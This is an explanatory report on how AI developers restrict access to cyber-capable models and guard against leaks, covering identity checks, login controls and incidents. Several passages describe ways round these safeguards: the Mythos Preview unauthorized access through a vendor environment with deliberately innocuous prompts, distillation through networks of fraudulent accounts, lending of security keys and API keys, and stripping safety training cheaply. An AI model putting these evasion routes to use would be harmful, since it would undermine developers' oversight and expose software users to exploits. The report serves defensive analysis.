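# Safeguards against leaks from restricted access to AI models

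## How restricted access to AI models works and what can leak from it

In a restricted-access program, an AI developer gives approved users a model, or permissions on a model, that the public does not get. As of December 2026, the main programs are for computer security. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started with Project Glasswing and now runs a broader Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, started with Trusted Access for Cyber and now takes applications under the name Daybreak. Both companies check applicants and then rely on those they approve to keep the model and its output from everyone else. Leaks can happen when an approved user lends out a login, forwards a file or talks about the work to someone outside the program.

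### Why a developer restricts a model and still shares it

Defenders and attackers look for software flaws in the same way. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the program of that name on April 7, describes a 27-year-old vulnerability that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine. The maintainers needed this information to write a fix, but an attacker who got it first could have used it to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic reported thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and said it did not plan to release the model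 to the public.

Sharing the model with nobody would also have been risky. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) forecast that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, restricted access gives defenders a head start that shrinks every month. Unapproved use of a restricted model also matters less once anyone can get a similar one, but a leaked vulnerability stays dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix.

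Another option is to release the model to everyone with filters that stop only attackers. Anthropic wrote in June that it did not have safeguards robust enough for that and knew of no other developer that did. It has since put strong models on general sale, but with safeguards that block most cyber work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls these safeguards conservative. Such blocks also affect defenders, many of whom were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). So an approved user today often receives permission to do blocked work on a model that the public can already buy.

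The effect of a permission depends on which layer of protection it removes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two layers. System-level safeguards operate outside the model, screening requests and blocking some of them. The model itself is also trained to refuse certain tasks. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the system-level safeguards for defensive work. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

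OpenAI measured the difference on an internal set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a sample request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. The test covers only tasks that Sol is trained not to do, so it understates how much Blue helps with everyday defense, but it gives an idea of how much more an outsider would gain from a Red login than from a Blue one.

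In 2025, policy researchers described a general strategy called differential access, which means shaping who gets AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Their example scheme has three tiers. Operating-system makers, security vendors and other defenders on whom many people depend get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors, startups and independent researchers get partial access, enough to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets a baseline model that blocks dual-use work. The researchers warned that the favored defenders would become valuable targets themselves.

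### The programs and their size

Glasswing began with 12 organizations, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. On June 2, Anthropic put the initial group at roughly 50 partners and announced about 150 more from over 15 countries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had been lobbying the company for access in the two months between the launch and this expansion. By October, the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

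On October 6 Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three access tiers and said that Glasswing's members would move into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sorts the tiers by kind of work. Defense Access covers tasks such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access covers finding weak points in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers the same testing on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. The 2025 proposal would have given the most access to the most important defenders, whereas Anthropic tells infrastructure operators that their importance alone does not qualify them for the top tier. On October 8 Anthropic (2026) added a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models and on-site engineers to the defenders of industrial control systems.

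Access to Mythos models has widened since April, when users had to belong to one of about 50 organizations. All three tiers now include Mythos models, and an individual researcher can apply for Defense Access, with a decision promised in about two days. Specialized Access, the top tier, allows up to 25 users per organization, so if all of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners filled their seats, it would have about 5,000 users. The actual number may be far lower, and Anthropic does not appear to have published it.

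OpenAI planned from the start to admit more people. The best figure for its program is second-hand and dates from spring 2026. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a third party's summary of a company post, reports thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In May the company launched Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as a more open but still gated answer to Mythos. Daybreak had three levels: the public GPT-5.5, the same model with Trusted Access for Cyber, and a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Blue and Red tiers followed in August.

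The old name, Trusted Access for Cyber, is still sometimes used. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described it as the system within Daybreak that controls who gets access. But the application form is now titled *Request Daybreak Access*, and applicants for the newest restricted model, which OpenAI introduced on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, use the same form. The company is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to the program's home page, *Daybreak*, so the number of users has probably grown well past the spring figure.

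Vetted users are also no longer the only people who benefit directly. OpenAI lets approved security companies build its cyber capabilities into their own products, and TechRadar gives Cloudflare and Cisco as examples. Anthropic's rules are narrower. An approved firm's staff can use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product whose customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Under these rules, only people the developer has checked can control the model, but other people receive the results.

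### Three kinds of leak

Suppose an approved bank uses a restricted model to look for vulnerabilities in a file-transfer program that thousands of other companies also use. The model finds one and writes a working exploit.

An **access leak** occurs when someone the developer did not approve uses the restricted model. For example, an analyst at an approved bank might lend his login to a friend at another firm, who then uses the model to scan software of his own choosing.

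An **artifact leak** occurs when someone passes on a concrete model output, such as a report, a transcript or exploit code. For example, an analyst might email an exploit written by the model to an outsider.

A **knowledge leak** happens when someone passes on what they learned from a model's output without sharing the output itself. For example, an analyst who used the model to examine a program might mention over dinner at a conference that the program mishandles very long file names. A skilled listener would then know where to look for a flaw, even without seeing the output.

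An access leak is the most open-ended of these, because the friend can keep asking new questions. The developer also has the best chance of noticing this kind of leak, since each question passes through a system it can monitor, and it can stop further questions by closing the account. The emailed exploit covers only one flaw, but nobody can take it back once it is sent. The leak at the conference dinner leaves no document for an investigator to examine.

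Knowledge of a vulnerability can be sensitive on its own, as Anthropic's handling of its own discoveries in April illustrates. For many vulnerabilities without a fix, the company published only a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to reveal the specifics once a fix was in place. A hash is a short string computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but it lets anyone confirm later that the text existed and has not changed.

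Plenty of information is supposed to leave the bank. A vulnerability report does no good until it reaches the people who maintain the file-transfer program, and Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck in security work. A safeguard therefore has to allow a report to the maintainers but catch one going to a broker of stolen exploits, even though the text of the two may be identical.

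All three kinds of leak are different from the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. Customers of the restricted programs send prompts to a hosted service and get outputs back, but they never receive the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do as a result: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access or shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

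A stolen copy's refusals offer little protection either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They were writing about weights that a developer publishes, but a developer has no more control over a stolen copy. Preventing theft depends on securing the servers and staff that hold the weights. Checks on customers do little to prevent it, because the bank's analyst, even if disloyal, has only his login and what he has read.

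### What a safeguard can do about a leak

A safeguard can serve five purposes. **Preventing** a leak means making it impossible or much harder, as when a login works only with a physical security key. **Deterring** a leak means leaving it possible but giving people a reason not to try, such as the risk of a lawsuit. **Detecting** a leak means learning that it has happened. **Attributing** it means showing which account, organization or person it came from. **Limiting damage** means reducing the harm after a leak, for instance by cutting off the account.

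Investigators can often detect a leak without being able to tell who was responsible. If the bank's exploit turns up on a criminal forum, that suggests a leak, but any approved organization that scanned the same program could be the source. There may also have been no leak, since a criminal could have found the flaw independently.

Most safeguards attempt more than one of the five. In the table, "main" marks a safeguard's chief purpose and "also" a secondary one.

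| Safeguard | Prevent | Deter | Detect | Attribute | Limit damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on applicants | main | also | | also | |
| Account controls, such as security keys, expiring credentials and seat limits | main | | | also | also |
| Usage logs: stored records of who sent what, when, and what came back | | also | main | main | |
| Per-customer watermarks: statistical patterns in outputs that identify the recipient | | also | also | main | |
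| Canary traps: slightly different versions of the same information for each recipient | | also | also | main | |
| Barium-meal tests: a distinctive item fed to one suspect to see whether it surfaces | | | also | main | |
| Honeytokens: planted fake items, such as an unused password, whose use raises an alarm | | also | main | also | |
| Contracts and confidentiality agreements | | main | | | also |
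| Revocation: withdrawing or narrowing access | | also | | | main |

Only two of the safeguards in the table are meant mainly for prevention, and both protect the login. They can stop the analyst's friend from using the model, but they cannot stop the analyst, whom the developer approved, from sending a file or describing what he read. Against those two leaks, a developer has to rely on deterrence, finding the source, and getting the flaw fixed before anyone uses it. OpenAI acknowledges part of this limitation, stating on its request form that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

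The programs do not use every safeguard in the table. In August, OpenAI said it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. It did not list watermarks or canary traps. A developer with this setup relies on monitoring to attribute a leak, and a log alone links the leak only to an account. Identifying the person behind the account depends on what the developer established about the applicant before granting access.

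## Checking who the user is

Anyone who applies to a restricted-access program makes claims about who they are, what their organization is, and whether they want the model for defensive work. Governments and business registries issue documents that support the first two claims, but no authority issues a document that proves what someone intends to do.

### From passport to approval

An eight-person firm that sells penetration tests, which are authorized attacks on clients' systems, might want Anthropic's Red Team Access. This access allows exploit development and is open only to organizations. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, and an administrator of the firm's account must submit it.

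She first verifies her own identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a passport, driver's license or national identity card. She needs the physical document, because photocopies, scans and digital licenses do not count, and she may have to take a live selfie with her phone. She also gives the firm's legal name, address and business registration number. Persona Identities, an outside company that verifies people and businesses, runs the check.

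For Defense Access, the lowest tier, she would only have to describe her security work and accept the terms. Organizations applying for that tier also attest to some basic login security. Red Team Access also requires evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm can apply with a single proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The firm of eight has neither, so it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

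A bank with its own red team must meet different requirements. It must show that it runs a serious security program, for instance through certification to the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 or a bug bounty program that has paid outside researchers for at least 12 months. It must also name the team and its lead, give a rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together, and the applicant must explain which tasks Red Team Access does not allow.

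Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It also accepts some evidence that is harder to check, such as a redacted test report, which may leave out the client's name, the detail that would let Anthropic confirm the test took place.

If Anthropic approves the firm, the approval covers only one account. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, gave the number of the approved account and said that any others would need their own applications. It was sent in September, before the three tiers existed. Even with approval, the firm of eight could not use the model on its clients' systems, because approval by default covers only a company's own code, products and infrastructure.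 To work on clients' systems, it would have to apply again, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off.

OpenAI collects similar identity information but publishes much less about what counts as professional evidence. An individual must be at least 18 and can apply only for Daybreak Blue. Persona runs this check too. It covers a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those banks run on new clients, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An organization submits a form, Persona emails the organization's contact person to verify the business, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. This approval does not cover security services sold to clients,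 so the firm of eight would need to go through a separate partner program.

OpenAI says it weighs an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so a genuine ID is not enough to gain access. An existing member wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, that they had completed Persona's check on a new account and were still refused. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn such a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

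Anthropic's detailed list helps honest small firms prepare, but fraudsters can also use it to learn which documents to fake. OpenAI gives less detail, so fraudsters have less to work with, but honest applicants are less sure what to prepare. Neither company appears to have published how many false applications it catches, so their results are hard to compare.

### What the documents prove

A passport is good evidence that a person exists, because a government checked the holder before issuing it. A business registration is similar evidence for a company, but registration numbers are often public, so an impostor could copy a real bank's. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the applicant belongs to the organization. Anthropic tells organizations to apply from an account on their own email domain. If the organization uses Claude through a cloud provider, the applicant has to run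 a command that shows they administer its cloud account.

Checking a company's registration won't expose a shell company, which is legally registered but does no real business. Anthropic requires small testing firms to be at least a year old, which stops someone from registering a company and applying immediately. A fraudster can wait a year, but the firm would still need certified testers and some evidence of past work.

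Intent is much harder to check, because defenders and attackers can make identical requests. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when it started its program in February. Professional credentials are ambiguous too. A certificate in offensive security shows that its holder can break into systems, a skill that is just as useful to a criminal. A CVE credit is better evidence, because it usually means that the applicant found a flaw and reported it, but it doesn't show whether they found others and kept them secret. A client reference shows only that a client trusted the firm with a network in the past.

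Both developers largely take applicants' word about their future plans. In OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian page of its application form, the English-language terms make a false or misleading answer a material breach of contract. This may deter a company with assets and a reputation from lying, but it doesn't help OpenAI check whether an answer is true.

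The developers judge users' intentions by their professional records. OpenAI began with automated identity checks in February and by April was adding tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Relying on professional records is reasonable because someone with a career in security has more to lose from a leak than a stranger does, but people with excellent records have leaked secrets in other fields. OpenAI claims that its checks and other safeguards together meaningfully reduce the risk of harm, but not that they stop all misuse.

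Identity checks are still useful when an applicant lies about intent. After a leak, the developer can investigate the applicant, sue them or report them to the police, unless they got in under a false name.

### How often remote ID checks fail

A remote check of a photo ID usually combines three tests. Software examines the document for signs of forgery, compares its photo with a selfie the user takes, and looks for signs that the camera is pointed at a live person (liveness detection). Each test targets a different kind of fraud. A forger who prints his own photo on a fake license will match that photo, so only the document test can stop him. Someone using a stolen but genuine license will pass the document test but has to fool the other two.

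The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for all three in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each kind of error. Many products failed to meet even the minimum threshold for stopping fraud.

| Test | Fraud it should stop | Products that stopped enough of it |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | A forged ID | 2 of 7 |
| Selfie match | Another person's genuine ID | 7 of 16, against impostors demographically similar to the ID's owner |
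| Liveness detection with no action by the user | A fake face shown to the camera | 1 of 12 |
| Liveness detection that asks the user to do something | A fake face shown to the camera | 3 of 6 |

Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports results for the two best products. Microblink's accepted 0.88% of fake IDs and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones, while Incode's accepted 13.79% of fakes and rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one unnamed product rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted more than 10% of fakes.

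These rates matter more if a fraudster can keep trying. If he submits a new fake each time and every attempt has the same chance of success, he would have a better-than-even chance of getting past Incode's product within 5 attempts and past Microblink's within 79. A real verifier should notice repeated fakes from the same phone long before the 79th, which is one reason to collect information about devices as well as documents.

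Matching faces is a more mature technology. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the department tested 16 products on 1,632 volunteers with three models of phone, and that ten products met every threshold. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median product's rate of false matches was 11 times as high when impostors were demographically similar to the ID's owner. Even so, Shufti, one of the best performers, reported only 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%.

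Results for liveness detection varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports a 1.7% failure rate for the one product that met the anti-fraud threshold without requiring user action. Another product, which required user action, stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users.

Strict checks also shut out honest people. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reported that in an earlier round of testing by the department, only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of products correctly verified at least 90% of legitimate users. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* described a study for the US General Services Administration with nearly 4,000 volunteers, in which one product wrongly rejected 53.1% of them. A developer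 can reduce such errors by choosing a better product, but it still has to decide how many fakes to accept in order to avoid rejecting genuine applicants.

None of these published figures is identified as Persona's, so its error rates could be much better or much worse. The document test also used IDs from only Maryland and California, whereas Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries. A product that checks IDs from that many countries has to be trained on more designs, probably with fewer examples of each.

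Current US digital-identity guidelines recommend document checkers with error rates below 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. That may be adequate for some uses, but a checker could meet the guideline and still accept one fake in eleven, which would be weak protection for a model that can write exploits.

Developers can also make mistakes in their own checks. On August 19, 2026, approved users of Daybreak Blue began reporting in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had lost access. OpenAI later said that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologized and told those users to apply again. OpenAI did not describe the fault, but telling users to reapply suggests that it no longer trusted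 some of its earlier checks.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The largest documented case of fake customers at an AI developer involved ordinary accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

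Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. For comparison, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025.

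Anthropic had not vetted these accounts for a restricted model; Project Glasswing did not start until April. The case therefore shows how easily someone can open ordinary accounts in bulk, but gives no failure rate for the checks described above. It is still a warning for the cyber programs, because fraudsters were evidently willing to pose as researchers to get in. Anthropic listed security research programs, along with educational accounts and startups, among the routes that fraudsters exploited most often, and said it had strengthened verification for all of them.

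Anthropic traced the campaigns mainly through network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. It linked some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. It got this evidence by watching what the accounts did, which suggests that a developer should keep checking customers after it approves them.

The problem continued after February. In September, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to pass their own customers' prompts to Claude and present Claude's answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by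 around 90 to 99%. That figure does not show how many fake customers Anthropic now keeps out, because it measures only the data they obtained.

Identity checks should work better against networks like these than against a single leaker. Distillation takes a huge number of exchanges, and a reseller who needs thousands of accounts will have a harder time if each one requires a different passport and a live face. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that when OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations using its programming interface in 2025, it allowed each ID to verify only one organization every 90 days. Under such a rule, verifying 20,000 organizations within 90 days would take 20,000 IDs. But someone who wants a restricted model to write one exploit needs only one account, and could pay a real security professional to apply with a genuine passport.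 That applicant would correctly pass every test in the Homeland Security trials.

### Handing a passport to an outside company

Many people dislike giving a passport scan and a picture of their face to a company they did not choose. A developer made this complaint about Persona in *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum. According to the post, Persona keeps face scans for up to three years and IDs presumably indefinitely, and OpenAI can retrieve the ID data through Persona's software. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reported that when Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes.

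Anthropic answers that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. It also says that it does not train models on the data and that its contracts allow Persona to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. These commitments address the fear of reuse, but part of the complaint is correct, because Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance when someone appeals a decision, and will disclose data where the law requires it. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page does not specify the period.

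Promises about how identity data will be used do not remove the risk of a breach, and people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. Applicants to the cyber programs face an additional risk, because a list of people with access to restricted models would help an attacker decide whose accounts to target.

An ID can also reveal a user's nationality. In October 2026, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

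Organizations can keep most of their employees' IDs out of Persona's files. Once Anthropic has approved a company, an administrator can add colleagues without a new application, and the published rules do not require an ID from each of them. For Red Team Access, the colleagues must belong to the team named in the application, and the company attests that it carries out background checks. Anthropic therefore relies on the company to know who is using the model.

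## Shared credentials and unapproved users inside approved organizations

A developer may approve a bank, but the bank's analysts, contractors and software use the model. They use credentials to prove that their requests come from an approved account. A credential can be a password, a physical security key, or a string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone with a working credential can use the model, even if the developer does not know about them.

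An analyst might lend a credential to a friend, a thief might steal one, or a manager might set up a single login for a whole team for convenience. Most login controls are designed to stop theft, and many do little to stop people from sharing access willingly. Approving organizations rather than individual users also makes it hard to apply rules about individuals, such as the US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

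### The Mythos Preview incident

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They had gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documentation and one unnamed person. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This material is good evidence that the group had access, but the account of how they used the model comes from someone with a reason to make it sound harmless.

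Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes a Bloomberg report that an unnamed person had permission to use Anthropic's models and related software because they had done contract work evaluating the models for another company. The group combined this access with an educated guess about Mythos's online location, based partly on details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group's members belonged to a Discord channel that hunts for information about unreleased models.

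AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) described the contractor's entry point as a computer system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors, a few of which help it develop models. Anthropic's checks on Glasswing applicants could not have caught this, because the contractor did not gain access through Glasswing.

The person told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. They said the group had avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried tasks like building simple websites, so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice. If that is true, the group did not learn about any vulnerabilities from Mythos. A monitor that checks only for dangerous requests could miss an unapproved user who makes harmless ones. The person also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

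Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." It said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity extended beyond that environment. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not name the vendor and that the full scope was still unclear the next day. The access lasted at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) stated on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published an end date or the results of its investigation.

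The Next Web called the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance, because the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's. But Anthropic may also have given vendor accounts too much access. If correctly guessing Mythos's location was enough to reach it, the system checked whether the contractor was an authorized vendor user but not whether the contractor needed Mythos. Security engineers try to avoid this by giving each account only the access its user needs.

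In Anthropic's system for customers, a company's administrator now divides its account into workspaces and chooses which of them get the restricted permissions. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the permissions apply only to requests from those workspaces, so knowing the model's name is not enough to use it. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether its vendors' systems work the same way.

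David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the roughly 40 approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often approved users share their logins or have them stolen, but a hypothetical rate shows how the risk grows with the number of users. If each user independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lending out a login in a given year, the chance of at least one loan that year would be about 5% in a program with 50 users and about 95% in one with 3,000.

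Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and the group had an advantage a foreign government might lack, since one member already had a contractor's access. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) concluded more cautiously that other groups might have got in too.

### Limiting the number of users

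In its higher tiers, Anthropic limits each organization to 75 users with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access. Every administrator of the organization's account counts toward the limit, so a company with three administrators has 22 Specialized seats left for its testers. If an organization goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the special permissions until it removes someone.

Administrators have a good reason not to add people casually, since one extra name can stop the whole team's work. But a team with 25 seats and 26 testers also has a reason to let two people share a login, and Anthropic's software can count accounts but not the people using each one.

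Defense Access has no default limit. Anthropic advises organizations to give it only to their security staff and to developers and others who do related work. Customers on its Team plan can't follow this advice because the permissions automatically apply to every user, including those whose work has nothing to do with security.

If an organization relies on outside testers, Anthropic says the testing firm should submit its own application to the program. This lets Anthropic check the firm, but it works only if the client doesn't give the testers an employee's login instead.

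### Making logins harder to steal or lend

Passwords are easy to lend and steal. In a phishing attack, a thief sends the victim to a fake login page and collects whatever the victim types. A one-time code sent by text message doesn't stop this attack, because the thief can quickly enter the code on the real site.

A passkey prevents this attack because the user has no secret to type. The user's device stores a private key, and the website stores the matching public key. When the user logs in, the site sends a random challenge, which the device signs with the private key. The device signs challenges only for the web address where the user created the passkey, so a fake page gets nothing it can use to log in.

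OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that from June 1, individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need a passkey or a physical security key. The Advanced Account Security setting also turns off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, shortens login sessions, and alerts users when someone logs in. Organizations could instead attest that their own logins were phishing-resistant. According to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, OpenAI tightened the rule from September 1, requiring individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey. Yubico makes security keys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a preferential price, so it has an interest in praising the rule.

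The second step matters for lending as well as theft. Some software passkeys sync between devices, and some password managers let users share them. The private key in a hardware passkey can't leave the device, so a lender has to hand over the device. However, OpenAI's support staff can't restore access to these accounts, so a sensible user keeps a backup key, and Yubico sells keys in packs of two. A lender could give a friend one key and keep working with the other. Login alerts could warn the victim of a theft, but a willing lender would ignore them.

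An approved user can share access without lending a key by logging in and letting someone else use the computer. Thieves can also skip the login by copying a browser's login cookie. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works, but they don't help much against an approved user who can sign in again for someone else.

### Replacing permanent keys for software

Programs can't tap a security key, so many use an API key, a long string they send with each request to the developer's programming interface. Anyone who copies the string can use it from another computer. Programmers often leave API keys in scripts and shared folders, where colleagues and intruders can find them.

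Anthropic has been phasing these keys out of the program. In the Claude Console, its site for customers who use the programming interface, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random time will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much safer than a key that works for years, but it still leaves enough time to write an exploit. A colleague can also give an outsider access indefinitely by passing on each new key.

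From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys in the Console. The higher tiers already require customers to turn them off there. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's cloud platform gives a program a signed statement of the program's identity, and the program exchanges it for a temporary token. This leaves no permanent secret for anyone to copy into an email, but someone who controls the server where the program runs can still use the program's identity.

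### What the customer has to vouch for

Anthropic can enforce seat limits and API key rules through software. It has less control over customers' offices, laptops and hiring, so it asks them to attest, or formally state, that they meet many of the other requirements.

For Red Team Access, an organization attests that it uses phishing-resistant logins, accounts on its own email domain and devices it controls. It also attests that it conducts background checks and restricts where its computers can send data. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices and single sign-on, which gives employees one company login for all their work systems. When an employee leaves, the company can cut off access to all those systems at once.

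| Control | What it makes harder | How someone could get around it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat limits | Adding many extra users | Two people share one account | Anthropic counts the seats |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stealing or passing on a password | Lend a security key or a signed-in computer | OpenAI for individuals; organizations attest |
| Expiring or banned API keys | Using a copied key for a long time | Pass on each new key, or use an approved server | Anthropic's Console |
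| Company-controlled devices | Using the login on a friend's computer | Lend the work laptop, or type in the friend's questions | The customer attests |
| Outbound network controls | Sending credentials or outputs to unapproved sites | Use a permitted channel, or photograph the screen | The customer attests |
| Background checks | Hiring someone with a known record of misconduct | Have no record yet | The customer attests |

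Attestations are useful because a large bank, for example, probably has most of these controls already, and its auditors may test them. But an honest administrator can be wrong about what happens in practice. A company may own every laptop on its official list while a contractor works from a personal laptop without the administrator's knowledge.

### Twelve analysts and one key

Suppose that twelve analysts at an approved bank all use one API key, which they keep in a shared script. An exploit written by the model then appears on a criminal forum. The developer searches its usage log and finds the same exploit in a response to a request made with the bank's key. Because the analysts share the key, it doesn't show who made the request. The network address doesn't either if the bank sends all its traffic through one address.

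A watermark has the same limit. It can trace an output only to the bank if each customer has a unique pattern, or only to a key if each key has one. If the system treats twelve people as a single user, even a perfect watermark can't distinguish between them.

The bank may be able to narrow the list of suspects with its own records. Door records might show that seven of the analysts were in the building, and their laptops might show that three of them ran the script around 2:12. That would leave three suspects, unless someone had given a copy of the key to an outsider. The developer would need the bank's cooperation, though, and the bank might not want to prove that one of its employees was responsible.

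Sharing a key also weakens deterrence, because each analyst knows that no one can use the log to single them out. It is also unfair to innocent analysts, who can't use the log to clear themselves.

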